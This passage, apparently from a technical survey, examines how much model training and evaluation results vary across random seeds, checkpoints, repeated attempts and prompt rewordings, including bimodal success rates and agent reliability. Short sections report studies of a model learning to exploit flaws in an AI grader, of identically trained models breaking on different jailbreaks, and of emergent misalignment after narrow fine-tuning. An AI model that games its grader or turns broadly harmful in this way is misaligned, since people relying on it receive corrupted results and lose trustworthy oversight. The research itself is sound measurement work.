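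The two figures are roughly consistent. The usual BoolQ test has 3,270 questions, so two versions disagree on about 170. Each question has only two possible answers, so one version must be right whenever they disagree. If each is equally likely to be right, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √170, or about 13 questions, which is 0.4 percentage points. The corresponding standard deviation for a single version is 0.28 points, close to the 0.24 that Zhou and colleagues observed.

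We should thus expect scores to vary little when seeds change many answers independently. On a test of 1,000 questions, independent changes produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. When scores vary by much more than that, many answers must have changed in the same direction, as happens when a run fails to learn a skill. A company that replaces its model with a retrained copy may therefore see the same benchmark score even though many users get different answers.

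Zhou and colleagues also found that the amount of fine-tuning data only weakly predicted the spread in scores, with a correlation of −0.25. Two of the tasks had high variation despite fairly large datasets.

### Spread that changes irregularly

In some experiments, spread shrinks steadily as training data grows instead of keeping a constant ratio. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, trained small neural networks to predict quantities such as electricity use and the position of a robot arm. They used between 10 and 2,000 training examples and repeated each experiment 50 times, with a new random sample of examples and new starting weights each time. They measured error with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a predicted range of outcomes with the actual outcome. Lower scores are better.

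They described the variance between repetitions by a power law:

variance ≈ C / n^α

Here n is the number of training examples, and C and α are constants fitted to the data. One method, MC Dropout, predicts a range by running the network many times with random parts switched off. For this method, the law explained 89% to nearly 100% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. On the robot-arm data α was 1.3, so ten times as many examples cut the standard deviation by about 78%. Zhan and colleagues fitted these curves to all their results at once, so the figures describe how regular the trend was and don't test how well it predicts results for larger datasets.

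By contrast, the law explained only 16% of the variation on the robot-arm data for a single network trained to output its own estimate of uncertainty. The table gives the network's average error and the standard deviation between repetitions, along with results for the same method on a set of protein measurements.

| Training examples | Robot arm: mean error (SD) | Protein: mean error (SD) |
|---|---|---|
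| 50 | 0.70 (0.05) | 0.86 (0.08) |
| 100 | 0.62 (0.11) | 0.80 (0.19) |
| 200 | 0.65 (0.22) | 0.64 (0.09) |
| 500 | 0.83 (0.34) | 0.49 (0.01) |
| 1,000 | 0.27 (0.01) | 0.44 (0.01) |

On the robot-arm data, the coefficient of variation rose from 7% at 50 examples to 41% at 500, then dropped to 4%. The mean was also worse with 500 examples than with 50. Two other datasets, on bicycle rentals and electricity use, followed a similar pattern. The protein data is the clearest case of a smooth average with an irregular spread. The mean error fell at every step, but the standard deviation, which had been falling steadily, more than doubled between 50 and 100 examples. Anyone extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted a decrease.

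Zhan and colleagues trace much of the irregularity to the way these networks learn. For each example with true value y, the network outputs a prediction μ and a variance σ², and training minimizes

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The gradient that corrects μ is proportional to (y − μ)/σ². A network that makes a bad prediction can reduce its loss by predicting a larger variance σ², but this also weakens the correction, so some runs get stuck with poor predictions and high predicted variance. With a modified objective that weakens this effect, the power law explained 95% of the variation on the robot-arm data. Training for longer or choosing the best of several runs helped much less.

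These networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the spikes did not appear when Zhan and colleagues tested classification tasks. We can't tell from these results whether large language models behave the same way, but the results do show that changing the training objective can turn an unpredictable spread into a predictable one.

### Spread in loss and after fine-tuning

Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained language models with about 50 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Loss could be measured more precisely in the larger models because it varied less from one piece of test text to another. This lowers test-sampling error but does not show whether larger models also vary less between training seeds. Ajroldi and colleagues measured that variation at only one size, about 50 million parameters, with five seeds.

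At that size the standard deviation between seeds was 0.0027, about four times the test-sampling error. It was up to three times larger with higher learning rates or smaller batches, which make each training step noisier. Changing these settings affected the spread about as much as the whole range of sizes and training lengths did in the image-generation study. Spread measured on a small model may therefore be a poor guide to the spread of a large one trained with a different learning rate.

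The same project shows how random variation between training runs limits forecasts of the average. Ajroldi and colleagues predicted the loss of models with 1.7 billion parameters from smaller ones, using a version of the power law that lets model size and data interact. The typical error was 0.0056, roughly twice the seed-to-seed standard deviation at 50 million parameters. If the larger models vary by a similar amount, even a perfect law for the average would often miss a single run's loss by about half that error.

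Fine-tuning can produce much larger differences. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used three different seeds to train a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Changing the seed moved scores about twice as much as the test's usual error bar. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but with only three runs, its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7. The first and third runs alone would have given an estimate of 0.14 points.

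The weak version did badly because it scored only 35.6 on logic problems, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 for the others, and failed to write its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3%. This looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation around a mean.

The length of the model's written reasoning varied slightly more across the three versions than its accuracy did, with a coefficient of variation of 7% compared with 6%. The experimenters considered length much more stable, since the median was 132, 148 and 152 words. It looks stable because fine-tuning changed it far more, from a median of 1,010 words in the original model to about 150. Accuracy differed by 7.7 points between the best and worst seeds, more than any change to the data or the recipe moved it. The experimenters calculated that they would have needed about 11 seeds for each recipe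 to detect their largest effect on accuracy reliably, and about 40 to detect an effect half that size.

### Movement between checkpoints

Scores also vary within a single run. While the learning rate is high, each batch pulls the weights in a slightly different direction, and answers to borderline questions flip back and forth. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which makes these shifts in the weights smaller.

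The raw standard deviation across checkpoints mixes these fluctuations with genuine improvement. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models learn better after a short warm-up on artificial sequences of brackets. To reduce the problem, they compared pairs of runs, subtracting the score without the warm-up from the score with it at each of six checkpoints in the second half of training. Improvement common to both runs canceled out.

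For a pair of models with three billion parameters, the average gain over ten benchmarks was 1.9 points, with a standard deviation across checkpoints of 0.5. Individual benchmarks were often noisier, and their noise depended more on the test than on the size of the model. For models trained on ordinary web text, the standard deviation of the gain on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short descriptions, was 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 points at 500 million, one billion and three billion parameters. On COPA, a test of reasoning about causes and effects, it was 2.1, 2.7 and 2.5. A forecaster could predict much of this difference from the number of questions in each test. The usual version of COPA has 100, so one changed answer moves the score by a full point, while HellaSwag has about 10,000.

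Some changes between checkpoints are too large for that explanation. Yamaguchi and colleagues extended the three-billion-parameter runs on web text to 100 billion tokens and tested the models on BLiMP, which measures how well a model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The model with the warm-up trailed the other by 0.7 points after 84 billion tokens and by 15.5 after 100 billion, even though its lead in average score on the ten other benchmarks had grown from 0.8 to 1.6 points. An evaluator who tested only one checkpoint could reach a very different conclusion about grammar depending on which one it was.

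Heineman and colleagues used late checkpoints in place of extra seeds. Comparing these checkpoints may well show which benchmarks are noisy, but it cannot detect luck that affects a whole run. In the image-generation study, the ranking of seeds after 1.1 million steps had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.81 with the ranking after two million, so a run that was behind halfway through tended to stay behind. Comparing that run's later checkpoints with one another does not reveal the disadvantage, because they all share it. Similarly, the checkpoints of a Pythia run that trained normally do not reveal that two other seeds failed.

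Early checkpoints are also a poor guide to which seeds will perform best. After 200,000 steps, the ranking of seeds had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.61 with the final ranking.

### The largest models with many seeds

Researchers have published sets of repeated language-model runs since at least 2021. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of GPT-2 models with up to 355 million parameters from that year and 25 runs of BERT, an older type of language model, from 2022. The largest models in their survey are ten Llama-2-7B models, each with seven billion parameters, which Madaan and colleagues trained from different seeds in 2024. They trained each model on 210 billion tokens, around a tenth of what Meta used for the released Llama 2. They analyzed 21 checkpoints but did not release them, so outside researchers cannot use them to test new forecasts of spread.

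Larger experiments have far fewer repetitions. The Greek fine-tuning project used three seeds on a 35-billion-parameter model, and all three versions started from the same pretrained weights, so only the last stage of training varied. Yamaguchi and colleagues pretrained two of their three-billion-parameter setups with three seeds each. The largest model in this evidence that was pretrained from scratch with about ten seeds has seven billion parameters, and applying its results to a model many times larger means extrapolating the spread as well as the average.

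## When training runs split into successes and failures

Some training runs produce a model with a given skill, while others using the same recipe produce models that lack it almost entirely. The scores are then bimodal, meaning they fall into two clusters, with few near the average. A standard deviation describes such results badly, and a forecaster does better to predict what share of runs will succeed.

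### Why a standard deviation misleads

Let q be the probability that a run succeeds, m₁ the average score of successful runs and m₀ the average score of failed runs. Then

mean = q·m₁ + (1 − q)·m₀

between-cluster variance = q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)²

The variance formula applies the law of total variance, with success or failure as the source of randomness. Total variance also includes differences among successful runs and among failed runs, but these add little when the clusters are tight.

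Suppose successful runs score 0.9 and failed runs score 0.1:

| Success probability q | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The standard deviation across runs is largest when half of them succeed. As models grow and more runs learn the skill, it rises and then falls, so a trend fitted to the rising part would soon predict an increase when the standard deviation is falling.

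When q is 0.9, the range within two standard deviations of the mean is 0.34 to 1.30. The top of that range is impossible, and the range excludes every failed run. Failed runs lie three standard deviations below the mean, where a normal distribution would put about one run in 740, but here one run in ten fails. When q is 0.1, the same calculation gives −0.30 to 0.66 and excludes every successful run, which is the worse mistake if the skill is dangerous.

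Small samples often hide the split. If 90% of runs succeed, a sample of five has a 59% chance of containing no failures. When it contains none, its standard deviation reflects only the small differences among successes.

If the forecaster already knows the two cluster scores, the mean determines the rest:

between-cluster variance = (mean − m₀)(m₁ − mean)

With clusters at 0 and 1, this becomes p(1−p), the variance of a pass/fail result. The effect of an error in q depends on the value of q. A forecaster who expects 40% of runs to succeed when the true figure is 50% gets a mean 16% too low and a standard deviation only 2% too low. One who expects 1% when the true figure is 10% gets a mean 40% too low and a standard deviation 67% too low. So the spread is easier to forecast than the mean when outcomes are evenly divided, but harder when success is rare.

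### Hundreds of small models

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained enough models to see the clusters directly. They used small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) and two arithmetic tasks. For addition, the models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. For counting, the models had to list every number from one given number to another. They trained on sequences of length up to 30 and were tested on length 60. The researchers trained 200 seeds of each model size for addition and 250 for counting. They varied depth (the number of layers) separately from width (the number of attention heads in each layer). Attention heads combine information from different parts of the input.

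At many model sizes, the accuracies formed a high cluster and a low one. This can explain sudden jumps in published scaling curves. Researchers usually train one model per size, so the curve jumps when one size happens to produce a failure and the next a success. On the counting task, models trained with one seed number improved abruptly at a certain size, while models trained with another improved in a nearly straight line. A seed number has no consistent meaning across sizes, so the two curves differ by chance.

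The most common result can jump even when the probability of success changes gradually. In the example above, raising q from 45% to 55% moves the most common result from 0.1 to 0.9, but the mean only from 0.46 to 0.54. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with addition problems. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain model size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy, and the average accuracy of those runs, mostly rose gradually.

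The high cluster appeared suddenly when depth went from two layers to three in models with eight heads per layer, and when width went from one head to two in six-layer models. Zhao and colleagues interpret these points as the minimum capacity needed to learn the task. On the counting task, one-layer models of every width failed the longer test, though they were nearly perfect at the lengths they were trained on.

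These steps are coarse because layers come only in whole numbers, and even 200 failures in 200 runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5%. Still, above the threshold the success rate changes slowly enough that extrapolation might work, whereas below it every run fails and the scores don't show how close the threshold is. Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasters should predict both the chance of success and the performance of a successful run, but they did not test such forecasts on sizes left out of a fit.

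The success rate does not always rise with model size. In four-layer models on the counting task, average accuracy fell as width increased over a certain range, then recovered. The successful runs kept improving with width throughout that range, but fewer runs succeeded.

### Clusters in language models

Because training hundreds of full-sized language models would be too expensive, Zhao and colleagues took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and repeated this 80 times for each main comparison.

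When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near 0%. At 10%, the copies split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or better. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that scores near 0% is not giving valid answers. The two groups therefore mainly separate copies that had learned the answer format from those that had not.

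A histogram can show two humps by chance, so Zhao and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test. The test finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves. For the smaller model's loss on MMLU at the 10% mixture, a distribution with one peak would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. This result is evidence against a single peak, but the test doesn't give the number of clusters or the share of runs in each.

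The 1.5-billion-parameter copies did not split this way at 10%. All of them scored around or above chance. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to model size, but they trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so longer training may explain part of the difference.

They also trained small language models from scratch, with 80 seeds per setup, to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main auxiliary. Only the second rule is correct English, and the test sentences distinguish the two. With three layers, accuracies clustered around 70%. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. Here, each larger model followed one rule more consistently, but the spread grew because different runs followed different rules.

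The distribution of training loss across 80 seeds had one smooth peak, even though loss on MMLU was clustered. A developer could forecast training loss accurately and still not know whether a particular skill would appear.

### Are the jumps an artifact of the metric?

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger language models, and called them emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a task requires a 40-digit answer with every digit correct, and the model gets each digit right independently with probability r. The chance of a fully correct answer is r⁴⁰:

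| Accuracy per digit | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 13% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

The model improves steadily, but the exact-match score stays near zero and then shoots up.

The same scoring can also create false clusters. Runs with per-digit accuracies anywhere between 50% and 90% would all score below 2%, so a wide, continuous range of ability would look like one tight group of failures.

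Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with a continuous measure, which separates very bad runs from slightly bad ones. For each answer, they took the model's loss on its worst token, then averaged these losses over the test. The addition runs still formed clusters. In the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out, though a separate hump remained visible. On MMLU, the runs formed clusters in loss that did not show up in accuracy, because models with different losses had all scored close to zero accuracy.

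This result shows that the scoring rule isn't the only cause of the split in these tasks, but it doesn't show that every reported jump is real. Zhao and colleagues mention that, in Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis, only 8% of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, remained emergent. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all of them. A forecaster can plot the distribution of loss across many seeds to check for a split. If it has a single peak that moves steadily with model size, an ordinary trend may be enough. If it has two peaks, the forecaster also needs to predict the success rate.

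### Attention patterns and random timing

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model when a skill appears, using the same 50 Pythia runs that van der Wal and colleagues analyzed. In one test, the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9 and then repeated the list up to 8, and the model had to predict 9. The researchers counted the skill as present once the correct token became the model's most likely prediction, and they searched the saved checkpoints for when this happened.

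All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Among the successful runs, the timing varied widely, though larger models learned earlier on average. The choice of checkpoint can therefore matter as much as the choice of seed, because halfway through training one run may have learned the task while another will only learn it later.

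The skill appeared together with new attention patterns, which are tables of weights that set how strongly each earlier token influences a calculation. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, one head concentrated its weight on the previous token and another on the token to be copied.

To test whether these patterns caused the change, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had the skill with the one just before it. They fed both the same prompt, copied one head's attention pattern from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They did this for every head, then inserted the patterns from the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once. This recovered most of the improvement, though the rest of the earlier model was unchanged. They found similar results for three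 other skills, including continuing a numbered list and working out which person in a sentence receives an object.

They also present the sharp rise in the correct token's probability as evidence against the metric explanation, but this is weaker than the evidence from loss. If the loss on a token falls from 10 to 5, its probability rises only from about 0.005% to 0.7%, so a graph of probability can look flat while the model improves a great deal. The copying experiment is more convincing because it changes only the attention patterns.

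Further experiments suggest why learning a pattern depends on luck. In one artificial task, the model was given 16 random bits and had to calculate 16 new ones, each from a particular set of three. Its loss fell in sudden steps as it learned which bits to combine, and the order and timing of these steps varied with the random seed. When the researchers biased the model's attention toward the correct bits, it learned almost immediately. Finding the right bits was harder with longer inputs and easier with more attention heads.

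Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for useful patterns independently. Under that assumption, if one head has probability h of finding the pattern, a model with H heads succeeds with probability

q = 1 − (1 − h)^H

If h is 5%, then 8 heads give a 34% chance of success, 16 give 56% and 32 give 81%. This would produce the gradual rise in success rates that Zhao and colleagues measured. But nobody has fitted the formula to real training runs. Many skills also need several heads to learn complementary patterns, which would make success rarer than the formula predicts.

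### Predicting which runs will succeed

The attention study by Baherwani and colleagues explains successes after they happen, but it does not predict from the starting weights or early checkpoints which seeds will succeed. Copying the attention pattern requires a later checkpoint of the same run that already has the skill, so it can't be done for a run that never learns the skill. The useful heads also varied between prompts. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 heads for two prompts testing the same copying skill overlapped by about 23% on average, compared with 5% expected by chance.

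Other attempts at early warning have the same limitation. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all such evidence is retrospective, meaning researchers identify the finished mechanism first and then trace it back through saved checkpoints. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that internal measurements such as gradient size did not reliably change when fine-tuning turned a model's behavior harmful.

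Predicting a finished model's behavior on unusual inputs is more feasible. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were balanced. A model could check that the parentheses nested properly or merely count them, and both methods gave the right answer on all ordinary examples. On strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, the models split into groups. Li and colleagues could predict a model's group from its attention patterns on ordinary examples alone, including for models left out when building the predictor. Such a method could help an evaluator decide which finished models need more testing, but it would not help a developer decide which run to start.

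Forecasts made before training have sometimes worked. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, with another language model grading the answers, and tried to predict which flaw in the grading the model would learn to exploit. Its measure took into account how often the grader accepted each trick and how often the model already tried it. In all six runs with two rare tricks, the measure correctly predicted which trick would win and roughly when it would take over. But these runs differed in measurable ways before training began. For runs that use the same recipe with different seeds, someone would have to find such a difference in the random weights or the order of the data.

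Forecasting the success rate is less ambitious than predicting which seeds will succeed. Barez and colleagues describe a related method, in which Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether the skill would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. That forecast applies to a model size and doesn't give a probability for an individual run.

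Even measuring a success rate takes many runs. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error of the estimate is 16 percentage points with 10 runs and 3.5 with 200. Ten successes out of ten, as in the larger Pythia models, are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

Drawing conclusions from one run is even riskier. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) examined tiny models that memorize their training examples and only much later, in some runs, learn the general rule. Single runs had suggested that the number of processor threads determined whether this delayed learning occurred, that graphics processors suppressed it, and that there was a hard limit on what the models could learn. None of these conclusions held when the researchers repeated the experiments with more seeds.

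### What reinitialized layers reveal about large models

The Qwen experiment is the closest of these studies to a modern language model, but replacing two parts of a model is very different from retraining it. All 80 copies started with the same pretrained weights in the remaining layers. Continued training then adjusted every layer, but the copies still shared any good or bad luck from the original pretraining. Full retraining would start every layer from new random weights, and could create splits that this experiment cannot detect.

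Replacing layers could also exaggerate the split. The original models could already answer MMLU questions. The copies had lost the layers that turn internal calculations into words, and had to relearn how to produce answers from limited data. Failing to recover an answer format after such damage may have little to do with failing to discover a skill during ordinary pretraining. Zhao and colleagues also looked for clusters where they expected them, near the point where the skill first appears, by varying the share of MMLU questions. Their experiment shows that training runs of a 0.5-billion-parameter language model can split this way, but not how often this happens with the models that companies release.

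Whether the problem shrinks with model size depends on the skill. A given skill usually becomes more reliable as models grow, as the repetition task did in Pythia. But developers build larger models partly to gain skills that smaller ones lack, and the small-model results suggest that success is least certain for skills a model has only just become large enough to learn. A frontier model could therefore be reliable at everything its predecessor could do, while its newest abilities still depend partly on luck. Nobody has published enough repeated training runs of a frontier model to check.

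If training runs do split into successes and failures at large scale, a safety test of one model is weaker evidence about its training recipe than it appears. Suppose a recipe produces a dangerous skill in 30% of runs. There is a 70% chance that the first model lacks the skill, in which case a test would not find it. If the developer then retrains with the same recipe, the new model still has a 30% chance of having the skill.

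### Safety outcomes across seeds

Safety training could in principle split in the same way, with most runs learning to refuse harmful requests and a few failing to. None of the experiments below establishes such a split. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), the largest, covered 150 models and found substantial differences between pretraining runs. But it had only three runs for each data recipe, so it could not show whether the results of one recipe form clusters.

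*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated each fine-tuning procedure with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Every version was considerably more harmful than the original model. The scores appear to vary moderately around a bad average, but five seeds would probably miss an outcome that affects one run in ten.

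Two clusters are more likely to appear in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure computer code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Some runs might produce models that learn only the narrow habit, while others produce models that are harmful in general. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for runs of the first kind. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, then compared pairs of runs in which one had learned the financial data at least as well as the other but behaved better elsewhere. The differences in behavior were small and shrank as they asked more test questions, so they found no clearly safer solution. They varied the schedule but not the random seed, so the result doesn't settle whether chance alone can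 produce one.

A sound test would keep the training recipe, starting model and evaluation fixed, change only the random seed, and report the score of every run. If one run in ten were unsafe, a developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe run.

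## Variation when one model repeats or rereads a task

Two sources of spread remain after training ends. A model can answer the same prompt differently on another attempt, and it can respond differently when someone rewords the prompt.

### Why answers differ at temperature zero

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, even though the software always picks the most likely next token and so should produce the same answer every time.

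The cause is the same rounding that makes two training runs with one seed end up with different weights. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Companies that serve models online process many users' requests in batches, and batch size can change the order of the additions, so an answer can depend on how busy the service is.

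Such tiny differences change the model's choice only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But once one token changes, the model continues from a different text, and the answers diverge. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers matched.

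Agents, which are models that act through software tools, vary further because web pages change and tools respond differently from run to run. Providers of reasoning models often don't let users set the temperature.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

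chance of success in all k attempts = p^k

Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k. They diverge quickly, as these figures for four attempts show:

| Success on one attempt | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| 97% | over 99.99% | 89% |

The first measure suits work where someone can easily recognize a correct answer, such as a proof that a computer can check. The second suits an agent that works unattended.

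For a whole benchmark, evaluators calculate each measure for each task, then average across tasks. The result depends on more than the average success rate, as in the earlier example of Model A, which always failed the same tasks, and Model B, which failed at random.

With two attempts, the gap between the measures is the chance that one attempt succeeds and the other fails, 2p(1−p). This is exactly twice the prediction variance, the part of the variance that comes from different answers to the same question, so running a benchmark twice is enough for a first estimate of the prediction variance.

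*EarthRecord* (2026), which tests agents on four decades of satellite imagery, includes three models with almost the same average but different consistency. Each model answered 226 questions three times. The percentages below follow from the published counts:

| Model | Average | At least one of three | All three | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% | 18 |
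| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 88.5% | 72.6% | 36 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7% | 89.8% | 68.1% | 49 |

DeepSeek Flash gave mixed results on almost three times as many questions as GPT-6 Astra, which a forecaster could not have known from the models' averages alone. All three models were much more consistent than they would have been if every question were equally hard, in which case they would have answered only 53% of questions correctly all three times. Consistency also depended on the kind of question. The six leading models gave mixed results on 13.7% of mapping questions but only 4.6% of questions answerable by calculating from recorded data.

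### Question noise and answer noise

Repeating a test reduces answer noise (prediction variance) but not question noise (data variance), which comes from some questions being harder than others. Comparing two models question by question removes much of the question noise. If A and B are the two models' results on a question, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when both models tend to fail the same questions, and subtracting it removes much of the effect of question difficulty. It doesn't remove answer noise, the random variation in individual answers, because that variation is independent between the two models. Answer noise is therefore usually the larger part of what remains. In Wang's comparisons on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, answer noise was about twice the question noise.

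Averaging repeated answers helps a great deal when answer noise is much larger than question noise. For two versions of one model in training, tested on 500 software problems, question noise was only about a sixth of answer noise. Averaging 36 answers per problem would cut the total noise to about a quarter. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by about 12 points before an ordinary comparison can rule out chance. Wang estimates that comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers lowers this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

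### Fifteen agents over two years

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents become more consistent as they become more capable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that people usually find simple but require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and an agent passes if it leaves the booking database in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

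The researchers ran each task five times with the original instructions and also tested five rewordings. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings to resemble real users' messages, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In separate tests, they made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

Their score for consistent outcomes is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

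where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. This equals one minus p̂(1−p̂)/0.25, where 0.25 is the largest variance a pass/fail result can have. A task with five successes or five failures scores 1. A single exception lowers the score to 0.36, and a three-to-two split lowers it to 0.04.

The researchers corrected this formula before final publication. The earlier version gave zero to every task with mixed results. *New Paper*, a post about that version, reported scores from 30% to 75%. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* now lists scores from 0.55 to 0.87, though the researchers also added models and fixed the agent software. They chose the new formula to describe the runs they observed, and its scores are too high when used to estimate a model's true consistency. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because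 a small sample often looks more one-sided than the true rate. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability score averages consistency, robustness to changes, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied considerably.

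Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Low accuracy may also explain part of the smaller models' consistency, because a model that nearly always fails has consistent outcomes. In Princeton's table, the least accurate agent succeeded 16.7% of the time and scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent with 71.1% accuracy scored 0.71.

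This score depends on accuracy, although the researchers meant their measures to be independent of it. An agent with 90% accuracy cannot score below 0.64, while one with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1. The score also differs from error-incoherence, the share of a model's errors that comes from inconsistency.

Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy more than tool failures did. Princeton's measure is accuracy after a change divided by accuracy before it, and it ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 for rewordings and from 0.81 to 1 for tool failures. This ratio measures a fall in average accuracy rather than the spread, so an agent that gained on half the tasks and lost as much on the other half would get a perfect score of 1.

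The evidence has several other limits. τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so the accuracy of an agent that passes 80% of them has a standard error of up to 8 points. Repeating the same tasks reduces only the part of that error that comes from an agent's answers varying between runs. The researchers used one set of agent software for each benchmark, and other software might produce a different pattern. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. They had to leave reasoning models at their default settings, so comparisons between reasoning models and others partly reflect this difference. Some agents could find GAIA's answers online or in a file until the researchers blocked access to them.

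Consistency also varies by benchmark. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a consistency score of 0.61 on one of the two benchmarks and 0.84 on the other. The score combines consistency in outcomes, actions and resource use. A forecast of consistency therefore has to specify the kind of work as well as the model.

### Easy questions, answered every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four closely related variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on repeated attempts.

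The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When passing required consistency across repeats and variants, the same five passed an average of 86% of question families (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Models within about two points of each other on a single try were therefore up to 12 points apart on consistency. For the weakest model, the gap between sometimes and always succeeding was 80 points.

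The best models' failures were still concentrated in certain families. Passing a family takes at least eight correct answers, because a model answers each of the four variants at least twice. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass at most 78% of families.

Kelly and colleagues built each family from a seed question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries, so the scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. This selection favors weak spots, and probably also includes some questions where a model was unlucky. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining errors, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text.

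Small error rates matter in long tasks, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. If each step has an independent 97% chance of success, an agent has less than a 50% chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake.

### How much of the wording effect is real

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) measured how accuracy changed with details such as spacing, separators and capital letters in prompts that included a few worked examples. For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, accuracy on the same task differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were still sensitive to formatting. How well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another.

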